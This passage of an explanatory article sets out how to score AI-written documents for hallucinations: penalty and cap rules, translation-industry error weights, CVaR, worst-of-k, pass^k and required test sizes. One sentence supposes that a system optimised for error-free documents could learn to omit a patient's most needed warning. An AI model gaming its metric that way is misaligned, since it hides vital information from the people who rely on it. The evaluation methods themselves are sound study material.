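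One response per prompt is also too few to show how consistent a model is. A model with a 70% pass rate might pass the same 70% of requests every time, or it might pass each request seven times out of ten. In the second case, a user could get a clean document the first time and a false claim the next time from the same request. FACTS Parametric grades each answer three times, which reduces the effect of an inconsistent grader but not of an inconsistent model. Kaleidoscope's testers ran their questions on three snapshots of each application, which helps to compare versions but doesn't show how consistent each version is. DeepHalluBench did repeat some of its tests.

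These methods do not easily distinguish invented sources from other errors. VeriScore's grader labels each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, and only supported claims earn credit. A search for *Harlow v. Pine County* would probably find nothing that contradicts the claim, since people rarely write articles to say that a case does not exist. The grader would then label the claim inconclusive, as it would a claim about a real but obscure case. Unconfirmed claims are common. Song and colleagues had human annotators check 320 claims against search results, and the annotators found support for only 55%. Failing every document that contains an unconfirmed claim would therefore reject many documents without showing that anything in them was invented.

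The audits of published papers from 2026 count invented references separately, but they measure how often authors submit such references, not how often a given model invents them.

Strict benchmarks, like averages, don't account for how serious an error is. FACTS Multimodal, the test with images, divides the facts about each image into essential and non-essential, but only to decide whether a response has left out too much. Any contradiction fails the response. One model described a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet and covered all four essential facts, including the yellow H and I that spell "hi". It failed because it said the artist's name was in white in a corner of the mural, when the name was in black below the mural.

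## How should a score treat one grave error among many sound claims?

Failing a response because it gives an artist's name in the wrong colour is too strict for most purposes, but an average is too lax if it drops only one or two points when a brief cites the fabricated case *Harlow v. Pine County*. Several scoring rules fall between these extremes, and they can rank the same documents in opposite orders.

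### Seven rules and three memos

Suppose three systems each write a legal memo of 50 claims. The slip memo gives one wrong page number. The *Harlow* memo rests its main conclusion on the case that does not exist and gets everything else right. The careless memo gets six page numbers wrong. Here are their scores out of 100:

| Scoring rule | Slip memo | *Harlow* memo | Careless memo |
|---|---|---|---|
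| Plain average | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail only for a grave error | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Claims weighted 3, 2 or 1 by importance | 99 | 97 | 93 |
| Fixed penalties: 3 for a minor error, 25 for a critical one | 97 | 75 | 82 |
| The same penalties, and a cap of 60 after a critical error | 97 | 60 | 82 |
| Lowest claim score | 80 | 0 | 80 |

A lawyer who has to file one of these memos should prefer the slip memo, then the careless one, and should not file the *Harlow* memo at all. Only the two penalty rules rank the memos in that order. The plain average scores the *Harlow* memo the same as the slip memo, and all-or-nothing scoring gives all three the same score.

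Weighting claims by importance helps little. In the table, each memo has 10 critical claims with a weight of 3, 20 moderate ones with a weight of 2 and 20 minor ones with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 90. *Harlow* lowers its memo's score by 3/90, while six wrong page numbers lower a score by 6/90. The memo with *Harlow* would rank lower only if a critical claim weighed more than six times as much as a minor one.

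Fixed penalties reverse it only when there are few wrong page numbers, because nine of them take off 27 points, more than one invented case does. The cap allows more of them, since the careless memo would then need 14 to score below 60. Taking the lowest claim score as the memo's score removes the trade-off. If a true claim scores 100, a trivially wrong one 80 and an invented one 0, no number of wrong page numbers can lower a memo's score as much as *Harlow* does. But a memo with fifty wrong page numbers then scores the same as a memo with one.

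### Important claims and serious errors

An important claim can contain a trivial error, such as a misspelt name in the leading case. A scoring rule that weights only by the claim's importance, and not by the error's severity, penalizes that misspelling as heavily as an invented case.

In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a language model to split a reference answer into points and rate each as critical, moderate or minor, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. One score is the weighted share of points that a response covers, with half credit for partial coverage, and another is the weighted share that it contradicts. They compared both scores with GPT-4o's rankings of responses to ten kinds of task. Coverage predicted the rankings better in seven. The two scores were practically tied on questions about contracts. Because the rankings came from GPT-4o, the result doesn't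 show what people who had to rely on the answers would have preferred.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested whether ordinary metrics detect a false central claim. They took GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 questions and had the model falsify the most important piece of information in each, such as Geronimo's tribe. For questions with a single answer, the FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Accuracy on the claims a model had labelled "vital" fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

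Wanner and colleagues' strictest measure flags a response if any vital claim is unsupported, so it applies all-or-nothing scoring to important claims only. It flagged 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the unaltered ones, because either GPT-4o or the grader had made mistakes. The measure worked less well for open-ended requests, such as a biography, where it flagged 74% of falsified answers and 53% of unaltered ones. A biography has no obvious central claim, so the model labelled about eleven claims per response as vital, and any one of them could trigger the flag. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights for a finer scale should come from.

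Systems with the same error rate can also differ in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models and had other models score each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention). Wang then measured how quickly errors became rarer as they got more severe, as seismologists do with earthquakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. But among the more serious errors, each additional point of severity made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral, a difference the error rate doesn't show. Severe errors also differed in kind from mild ones. Most mild errors were failures to recall a detail correctly, whereas fabrications made up 39% of the severe ones.

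It is difficult to get graders to agree on severity. The average of three human experts' scores had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the average of two model judges' scores had a reliability of only 0.55. When a model judge gave an answer a 2, for a moderate error, it was too harsh about a third of the time. The ranking of models by severity also changed almost completely when Wang merged the nine grades into five. Anyone who fails documents for "major" errors needs a written definition of a major error, and preferably more than one grader.

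### Penalties and caps in AgenticFinBench

*AgenticFinBench* combines most of these devices. Its 230 tasks come from real requests, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English, and range from what a fund invests in to a full company valuation. It compares 18 configurations, each a model paired with a *harness*, the program that runs the model and gives it tools.

Each task has its own marking scheme, which awards up to 100 points for answering the question well and deducts points for listed mistakes. A model then audits every factual claim in the response. It checks whether anything the agent had retrieved supports the claim and, where that evidence is missing or conflicting, looks for outside sources. Confirmed factual errors cost points according to their effect:

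| Error | Effect on the response | Penalty | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Does not weaken what the question asks for | 3 | 100 |
| Major | Weakens a substantive fact, explanation or comparison | 12 | 100 |
| Critical | Reverses the main conclusion, invalidates necessary evidence or breaks a key calculation | 25 | 60 |

The marking schemes also contain a "fundamental" level, which costs 80 points and caps the score at 20, for answers that turn the question's central concept upside down. The final score is:

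score = min(cap, max(0, points earned − penalties))

Errors with the same cause count once. If one misread figure produces five false claims, the response loses only the largest of the five penalties, minus any points already deducted for that error under the marking scheme. This is a sensible way to handle an error that spreads through a response, and it also keeps a grader that splits sentences into many small claims from penalizing a single mistake repeatedly.

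One agent attributed a fund's fee to active stock picking when the fund passively follows an index. This major error reduced the response's score from 92.5 to 80.5. In another response, Kimi K3 had earned 89.89 points for comparing two gold investments, but it told most investors to put 70–80% of their money in one and the rest in the other. The marking scheme treats such specific advice as a critical mistake. The penalty reduced the score to 68.64, and the cap lowered it to 60. The audit found no hallucination among the response's 68 claims, so a capped score does not always mean that a response contains a false claim.

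Before the audit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Pi harness led with 95.42 points. The audit lowered its score by 7.58 points, the largest drop of any configuration, and it fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. The table shows these two configurations and four others.

| Configuration | Score and rank | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Responses with a hallucination |
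|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI | 89.20 (1st) | 46 | 0.09% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | 87.84 (4th) | 127 | 0.62% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Codex CLI | 87.27 (6th) | 32 | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna on Codex CLI | 78.69 (15th) | 28 | 0.08% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on WorkBuddy | 71.27 (17th) | 42 | 0.92% | 27.4% |
| DuMate | 65.42 (18th) | 39 | 2.38% | 41.7% |

Across all 18 configurations, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucination. These counts are cautious because a claim counts as hallucinated only if nothing the agent retrieved supports it and outside evidence refutes it. Claims that the auditor could not settle are excluded. Errors copied from a bad source are also excluded, though they can still lower the score.

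DeepSeek on Pi shows the gap between the two rates most clearly. More than 99% of its claims passed, yet two in five responses contained a hallucination. Its responses averaged 127 claims. If errors were independent, about 55% of responses that long would contain one, so the errors clustered somewhat, but not enough to offset the length of the responses. For most configurations, hallucinations were more common in responses to harder questions. On average, 12.2% of responses to the simplest questions contained one, compared with 19.6% for the most complex.

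Oddly, a configuration with this record still came fourth. If the whole 7.58-point loss came from the responses with hallucinations, those responses lost about 18 points each, and the good marks of the others diluted that loss in the average. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.57 points lower, but only two of its 230 responses contained a hallucination. An investor who will act on a single answer without checking it should prefer Astra. Graded penalties give each response a fairer score, but averaging those scores hides grave errors again, which is a reason to look at the worst documents separately.

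The penalties bring scores closer to expert opinion. Financial experts compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. On random pairs, the marking scheme alone agreed with the experts 67.8% of the time. A flat deduction of 8 points per hallucinated claim raised this to 71.3%, and the full system of graded penalties and caps raised it to 73.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from simply deducting points for hallucinations. The full system had a larger advantage over the flat deduction on pairs whose order the audit had reversed. The experts agreed with the new order on 66.1% of these pairs and with the old order on 19.9%, while the flat deduction matched the experts on 54.7%.

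### When a falsehood costs more than a gap

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark built at Meta that penalizes a contradiction more than an omission. Its 1,813 questions are about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One example is how to prepare a plate of food shown in the photograph. Each question has a list of about 15 checks in three tiers: critical to the answer, valuable, and background.

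A language model judges whether the response meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of these four verdicts, the score for a tier is:

tier score = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

The total gives the critical tier a weight of 0.6, the valuable tier 0.3 and the background tier 0.1.

Suppose the critical tier has six checks, which is about the average, and a response meets five. If it omits the sixth, the tier score is 5/6, or 0.83. If it contradicts the sixth, the score is (5 − 2)/(5 + 2), or 0.43. The omission lowers the total score by 10 points out of 100, and the contradiction lowers it by 34. A writer unsure of the sixth point therefore gains on average from guessing only if the guess is at least 71% likely to be right. Under F1@K, by contrast, adding a claim can raise the score even when the claim is more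 likely false than true.

Omissions were still the main fault of the 14 models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 58.7%, missing 29.2% of the checks and contradicting 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 came third with 53.1%, missing 38.6% but contradicting only 2.6%. With about 15 checks per answer, that is roughly six contradictions in every ten answers for Gemini and four for Claude. Someone who worries more about false statements than omissions might reasonably choose Claude.

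GAMUT can miss fabrications because its judge looks only at the listed checks. If the list names seven acceptable dishes, mentioning an eighth doesn't change the score, whether that dish is real or invented. Likewise, an invented case in a legal brief would go unpenalized unless it contradicted something on the list. Yu and colleagues' contradiction score has the same weakness. These methods measure whether an answer is complete and whether it gets the expected points wrong, so a test for fabrication also has to check claims outside those points.

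### How translators score critical errors

The translation industry has graded errors by severity for years. Many companies use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that dates from 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes MQM as a list of error types and a scoring model that converts errors into penalty points. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity by how an error affects the text's usability. It also allows a reduced count for some recurring errors, much as AgenticFinBench penalizes errors with the same root cause only once.

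A minor error commonly costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. *LQM* (2026), a recent descendant of MQM, uses these values and divides by length:

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words), with a minimum of 0

With a weight of 25, one critical error gives a 250-word page a score of 90, a 1,000-word text 97.5 and a 10,000-word report 99.75. The weight makes the error more visible, but length still dilutes it, as in a plain average. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* sets out a similar formula that divides by the number of characters.

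Buyers of translations usually want a pass or a fail, so they set a limit on penalty points. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, give the example of five points per 1,000 words. At that limit, a critical error worth 25 points fails any text shorter than 5,000 words, but a longer text can contain one and still pass. Some schemes prevent this by treating a critical error as a "showstopper". Localazy's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, a glossary by a software vendor, lists the penalty for a critical error as 25 points or an automatic fail. With an automatic fail, every translation that has a critical error counts towards the share that failed, whatever its length.

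The value of 25 for a critical error does not come from any theory. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) tried 9, 10, 15 and 25. *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large 2021 study of machine translation, dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on context. For example, a wrong digit is trivial in a page number but may be fatal in a dose. This dependence on context is awkward for anyone who wants one scale for all documents, but it is consistent with how courts behave.

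### Objections to all-or-nothing scoring

One complaint about all-or-nothing scoring is that it punishes length. In AgenticFinBench, DuMate and DeepSeek on Pi each had a hallucination in 41.7% of their responses. Yet DeepSeek made more than three times as many claims, and its hallucination rate per claim was only about a quarter of DuMate's. If DeepSeek's responses had been as short as DuMate's, with the same error rate per claim and independent errors, only about 21% of them would have failed, so it seems unfair to score the two alike.

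Failing a whole document for one error penalizes longer documents, but the penalty reflects a real risk to a reader who relies on the whole document. If a system gets 1% of claims wrong and its errors are independent, a report of 200 claims has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Splitting the report into ten notes of 20 claims lowers the chance to 18% per note, but a reader who needs all ten notes still faces the same 87%. A score that hid this risk would mislead. The penalty is unfair, however, when systems are compared on documents of different lengths. Testers should therefore ask for documents of similar length or report failure rates separately for short and long ones. They should also score whatever unit the reader will rely on, so that nobody can improve a score by splitting files.

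People who buy translations take a middle position. One client told Gladkoff and colleagues that a single major mistranslation is enough to fail a one-page sample. A proportional rule would put the limit for seven pages at seven such errors, but the client would fail the sample at three or four. Gladkoff and colleagues model this tolerance with a logarithmic curve:

tolerated errors = *a* × ln(1 + *b* × length)

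If a one-page text fails at one error and a seven-page text at three and a half, *b* is about 0.6 and *a* about 2.1. A twenty-page text would then fail at between five and six errors rather than at twenty. Gladkoff and colleagues surveyed quality managers at three large companies, and the answers followed this kind of curve. But the survey mainly asked about minor errors, partly because serious ones affect readers differently. Allowing more errors in a longer text makes sense when the errors are merely annoying, but much less sense when one is an invented case, since a judge who finds it on page 40 is unlikely to excuse it because the brief is long.

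A second objection is that all-or-nothing scoring treats a minor mistake the same as a fabrication, as it did with the three memos. This is a fair criticism of a rule that fails a document for any error, but the rule is easy to fix. Testers can count only documents with a major error, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, or report one failure rate for any error and another for grave ones. However, graders may then disagree about how serious an error is as well as whether it is an error.

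Counting invented sources doesn't require a severity scale, because a case such as *Harlow v. Pine County* either exists or doesn't. A law firm could therefore track the share of briefs that cite at least one nonexistent case. Hospitals will find it harder to avoid judging severity. If a weekly dose of methotrexate is written as "daily", the drug is still real, and only someone who knows it can say that the error is worse than misspelling the name of the ward.

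The most serious objection to all-or-nothing scoring is that it rewards saying little. A system trained to maximise its share of error-free documents could learn to leave out the warning a patient most needs.

One option is an eligibility check like the one in FACTS Grounding, which fails a document that does not fulfill the request, however accurate it is. But this check sets only a minimum, so a cautious system can still score best by writing just enough to pass.

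Testers therefore also need to report coverage, the share of what a good document should say that it does say. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, show how to weight it. They retrieve documents on the question, extract the facts from them and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, they calculate:

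importance = *α* × relevance + *β* × salience

weighted coverage = importance of the facts covered / importance of all the facts

The constants *α* and *β* set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted coverage keeps a model from offsetting a missing warning with a few trivial facts. Jafari and colleagues found that models cover the most important facts better than the rest.

Keeping accuracy and coverage apart reveals choices that a combined score would hide. On a sample of LongFact prompts, with all facts weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered 44.4% of the reference facts and GPT-4o mini 42.6%. But the retrieved evidence supported only 28.6% of Gemini's claims, against 38.6% of GPT-4o mini's. Gemini wrote much more and gained less than two points of coverage. (The support figures are low for both mainly because the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted most claims.)

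Separate averages for cleanness and completeness still don't show how many documents are both. Suppose two systems each write 100 discharge notes. The first writes 95 clean notes, but only 50 of those include everything the next doctor needs. The second writes 85 clean notes, and 75 of those are complete. The first system has the higher clean rate, but a doctor could use more of the second system's notes as they stand. To count the usable notes, a tester has to record both results for each note.

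## How are rare but serious failures measured?

A count of usable documents doesn't show how bad the unusable ones are. If 25 of 100 discharge notes are unusable, a hospital also needs to know whether the worst of them give a wrong ward number or a wrong dose of methotrexate. Banks face a similar question about their investments, and their measures also work for documents.

### The worst share of documents

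These measures start by giving each document a *loss*, a number that rises as the document gets worse. The loss could be the number of false claims, the penalty points for them, or 1 for a failed document and 0 for a clean one. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the loss of one document from *risk*, which summarises the losses of all the documents. The most familiar kind of risk is the average loss. A *tail-risk metric* describes only the worst documents.

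The simplest tail-risk metric is a *quantile*, which people in finance call *value at risk*. The 95% quantile is the smallest loss that at least 95% of documents do not exceed. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss of the worst share *s* of documents:

CVaR over the worst share *s* = average of the quantiles from level 1 − *s* to level 1

Suppose 90 of 100 reports have no false claims, six have one, three have two, and one has twelve. The average is 0.24 false claims per report, and the 95% quantile is 1. The worst five reports have 12, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the average over the worst 5%, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 3.8. If the worst report had 40 false claims, the quantile would still be 1, but CVaR would rise to 9.4. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) favours CVaR because a quantile doesn't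 reflect how severe the failures beyond it are.

CVaR is much less useful when the loss is only pass or fail. Let *q* be the document failure rate. If *q* is at least *s*, every document in the worst share has failed, and CVaR is 1. If *q* is smaller, the worst share contains all the failures and some clean documents, so failures make up *q*/*s* of it. In short:

CVaR = the smaller of 1 and *q*/*s*

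If the loss is 1 for a failed output and 0 otherwise, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst 5% of outputs is the failure rate multiplied by 20, up to a maximum of 1. It is 0.4 at a failure rate of 2%, but 1 at both 5% and 50%, so it doesn't distinguish a fairly good system from a terrible one. CVaR adds information to the failure rate only if the loss counts errors or grades their severity.

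### When the clean rate and the tail disagree

Systems A and B each make 40 false claims in 100 documents, but A puts one in each of 40 documents and B puts eight in each of five. With the number of false claims as the loss, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | 60% | 95% |
| Average false claims per document | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 95% quantile | 1 | 0 |
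| 96% quantile | 1 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 1 | 1 |

B has far more clean documents, but each document in its worst 5% contains eight false claims, compared with one for A. B's quantile jumps from 0 to 8 between the 95% and 96% levels, so a tester could make B look perfect or very bad by choosing the level after seeing the results. CVaR changes more gradually but also depends on the chosen share. Testers should therefore fix the level or share in advance.

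Which system is better depends on how harm grows with the number of false claims in a document. Let *h*(1) be the harm from a document with one false claim and *h*(8) the harm from a document with eight. A's documents do 40 × *h*(1) of harm in total, and B's do 5 × *h*(8). B is better if a document with eight false claims does less than eight times the harm of a document with one, and A is better if it does more.

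B is better for a lawyer who files whatever the system writes, because a brief with eight invented cases is not eight times worse than a brief with one. A student reading an overview of company law should probably prefer A. One false claim in twenty does the student little harm, but eight in twenty may cause the student to misunderstand the whole subject.

Worst-claim scoring, which gives a document the score of its lowest-scoring claim, can disagree with CVaR for the same reason. If all false claims are equally severe, eight lower a document's score no more than one does, so B has the better average score. CVaR on the number of false claims counts all eight, so A ranks higher. The lawyer should not use that CVaR, because the number of false claims doesn't match the lawyer's harm.

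An evaluator can also combine the two methods by setting each document's loss to the severity of its worst claim, then averaging over the worst documents. Suppose a wrong page number has a loss of 20 and an invented case a loss of 100. All of A's false claims are wrong page numbers, while each of B's five bad documents cites an invented case. The average loss is 8 for A and 5 for B, which still favours B. But the CVaR over the worst 5% is 20 for A and 100 for B. Now even the lawyer should choose A, because a court will forgive many wrong page numbers more readily than one invented case like *Harlow v. Pine County*.

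Few tests of AI systems report CVaR. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports it as the average of the worst 20% of an agent's runs, alongside the single worst run and the share of runs that reach a set score. The single worst run is the least stable of these figures, since it can only get worse as testers add runs.

### The same request, many times

To find out how consistent a model is, testers can run each prompt several times and record the worst result.

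HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, measures how good a model's least helpful response is, as well as the model's average score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors helped OpenAI write the test's 5,000 scenarios and the criteria for scoring them. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its newer models' least helpful responses had improved greatly but still needed to get better.

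The *worst-of-k* score is the lowest score among *k* answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A tester who has collected *n* answers can calculate the expected lowest score for any *k* up to *n*. Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the scores from lowest to highest, and let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. Then:

expected lowest score = Σ *s*ᵢ × C(*n* − *i*, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*)

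If nine answers out of ten score 0.9 and the other scores 0.2, the average is 0.83. Half of all groups of five include the bad answer, so the worst-of-5 score, which averages the lowest score in each group, is 0.55. The worst-of-10 score is 0.2. Worst-of-*k* never rises as *k* grows, so comparisons between systems are fair only when they use the same *k*.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which models answered each of 60 medical cases ten times. When scored on the worst of ten answers instead of on one answer, MedGPT, a specialised medical model, lost about a third of its score, while Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 lost about two thirds. Several of the researchers work for MedGPT's developer, and all these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the size of the drops is more informative than the ranking. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action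 Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure for dental cases. An answer that breaks any rule in a safety check scores zero on that check, so a single dangerous piece of advice can determine the worst score.

If each attempt either passes or fails, the worst of *k* attempts passes only when all *k* do. The τ-bench benchmark introduced *pass^k* to measure the chance of that. It is easy to confuse with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run several versions of some code and keep the one that works, but someone who can't tell a good output from a bad one needs every attempt to be good, so pass^k is the better measure for them.

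If a task has a chance *r* of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent, pass^k is *r*ᵏ. When *c* of *n* attempts have succeeded, the standard estimate is:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over tasks

The average over tasks matters because the estimate for a single task varies widely. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula puts its pass^8 at 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. Over many repetitions of the test the estimates average 17%, but no single estimate is a good forecast.

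Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* has the opposite fault, giving too high a figure on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. *CARM* (2026) uses this method for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on problems from a mathematics competition. The model solved 70.4% of problems on a single attempt, and its worst-of-16 score was 44.4%. A problem that the model got right 15 times out of 16 still adds 0.36 to that score before averaging, despite the failed attempt. Even so, the score would have been only about 0.4% if every problem had been equally hard, so the model evidently solved some problems nearly every time and others rarely.

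Recent agents show the same pattern. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four models 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. An attempt succeeded only if it met every requirement, such as paying the right amount and waiting for approval. In half of the tasks, the model also had to deal with a simulated colleague who supplied information and changed instructions. The results for those 25 tasks were:

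| Model | Single attempts that succeed | Tasks completed in all eight attempts (pass^8) | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 8% | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 20% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 4% | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 0% | 3 |

Opus was slightly ahead on single attempts, but Sol completed five tasks on every attempt and Opus only two. There were also more tasks that Sol failed on every attempt, so a bank could more easily learn which jobs to give it. With only 25 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. On the other 25 tasks, which involved no colleague, Gemini succeeded in 38.5% of attempts, but there was no task it completed all eight times.

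A low pass^k can mean that a system is inconsistent or that it is consistently wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of verdicts on medical records, therefore also reports how often all attempts at a case give the same verdict, right or wrong.

Pass^k can also mislead someone who plans to give a system several different tasks. Sol's 20% is the chance that eight attempts at the *same* task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If a bank instead picked a task at random from a large pool of similar ones for each attempt, the chance that all eight succeed would be 0.425⁸, or about 0.1%. A law firm that files eight different briefs is in the bank's position, so it should start from the document failure rate rather than pass^8.

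### How many documents a test needs

Suppose a tester checks 300 documents and none contains an invented case. The failure rate need not be zero. If it were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent documents would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the number of clean documents needed to rule out a failure rate of *q* at this level is:

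*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*), or roughly 3/*q*

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of documents contain a fabricated claim, evaluators must check 299 documents and find none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for tests of harmful outputs. For a rate of 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. If one document in a sample of 300 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

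A rule that no document may fail can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would get through 300 documents without a failure only 22% of the time. Passing good systems reliably requires a larger test that allows a few failures.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean test should change someone's mind. Suppose a system's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts with no failures makes the higher rate about 14 times less likely relative to the lower one. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result makes the higher rate only 1.3 times less likely. A clean test of a given size is therefore weaker evidence when failures are rarer.

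Tests designed to provoke the failure can be far more informative than tests on ordinary requests. For example, a tester might ask for a precedent on a point that no court has decided. If, hypothetically, a system prone to invention fails this test 90% of the time and a careful one fails 10% of the time, a single answer without an invented precedent makes the odds that the system is the careful kind nine times higher. In practice, a tester would first have to measure the failure rates for both kinds of system. The test also doesn't show how often a system fails in ordinary use.

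Comparing two systems takes more documents than setting a limit for one. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be their failure rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about this many documents from each system:

*n* = 7.85 × [*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)] / (*q*₁ − *q*₂)²

Detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 3% takes about 1,500 documents per system. With about 770, the expected difference would be twice its standard error, but the test would miss it nearly half the time. Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.6% takes about 7,800 documents per system.

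Giving both systems the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose both systems fail on 2% of prompts, only the worse one fails on another 3%, and only the better one fails on another 1%. The failure rates are still 5% and 3%, but about 780 shared prompts are enough to detect the difference. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of a model on 104 booking tasks and found a gap of 9.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would have given a standard error of about 4.8.

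Running each prompt several times is a tempting way to get more documents, but the results are not independent. A prompt about an obscure point of law may produce an invented case nearly every time. The design effect applies to documents from one prompt just as it does to claims in one document. With *m* documents per prompt:

effective number of documents = actual number / [1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation]

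The correlation here is between failures of documents from the same prompt. The next table shows what 300 documents with no failures can establish.

| Source of the 300 documents | Correlation | Effective number | Approximate upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one document each | None | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 prompts, ten documents each | 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 30 prompts, ten documents each | 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
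| 30 prompts, ten documents each | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate how correlated repeated runs of the same prompt are, so with 30 prompts the only safe upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. Testing 300 different prompts is a much better way to measure the failure rate, although repeated runs are better for measuring consistency.

Milletarì and Kundu show the same problem with simulated data. They generated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks and estimated the average success rate at 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. The 400 runs therefore gave only as much information as about 47 independent runs, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between runs of the same task. At that correlation, no number of runs of the same 20 tasks would give more information than 50 independent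 runs.

The correlation between attempts at the same task varies greatly across models. In the *Bank-World* tasks with a simulated colleague, the published pass^2 figures imply a correlation of about 0.75 for Sol and 0.12 for Grok, so each model's 200 attempts gave about as much information as 32 independent attempts for Sol and 110 for Grok. Rupawalla allowed for this by resampling whole tasks, which gave a 95% interval for Sol's success rate of 25.5% to 59.5%, nearly twice as wide as Grok's.

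Many published tests are run only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that papers about agents often report only the average success rate, and too often from a single run.

### Putting a limit on the tail

Tail-risk metrics calculated from a test are estimates, and often poor ones. In a test of 300 documents, the CVaR over the worst 5% is calculated from only 15 of them. Statisticians have therefore developed upper limits for quantiles and CVaR that hold with a stated confidence, whatever the shape of the loss distribution.

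*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) derives such limits from the ranked losses instead of their average. The simplest case uses only the largest loss. If 59 documents are independent, the chance that all of their losses fall below the true 95% quantile is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The largest loss among the 59 is therefore an upper limit for that quantile with 95% confidence. The same calculation for the 99% quantile requires 299 documents, as in the test with no failures.

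Zollo and colleagues used these limits to choose the standing instructions for a chatbot. They tried 20 sets of instructions on 3,500 user queries and scored each response for toxicity from 0 to 1. To pass, a set had to give 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses would score no more than 0.05. On new queries, the set with the highest average helpfulness missed the 92.5% target, while the most helpful set that had passed met it. The two sets were almost the same in tone, one asking the model to "be friendly" and the other to be kind, so reading them would not have shown which was safer.

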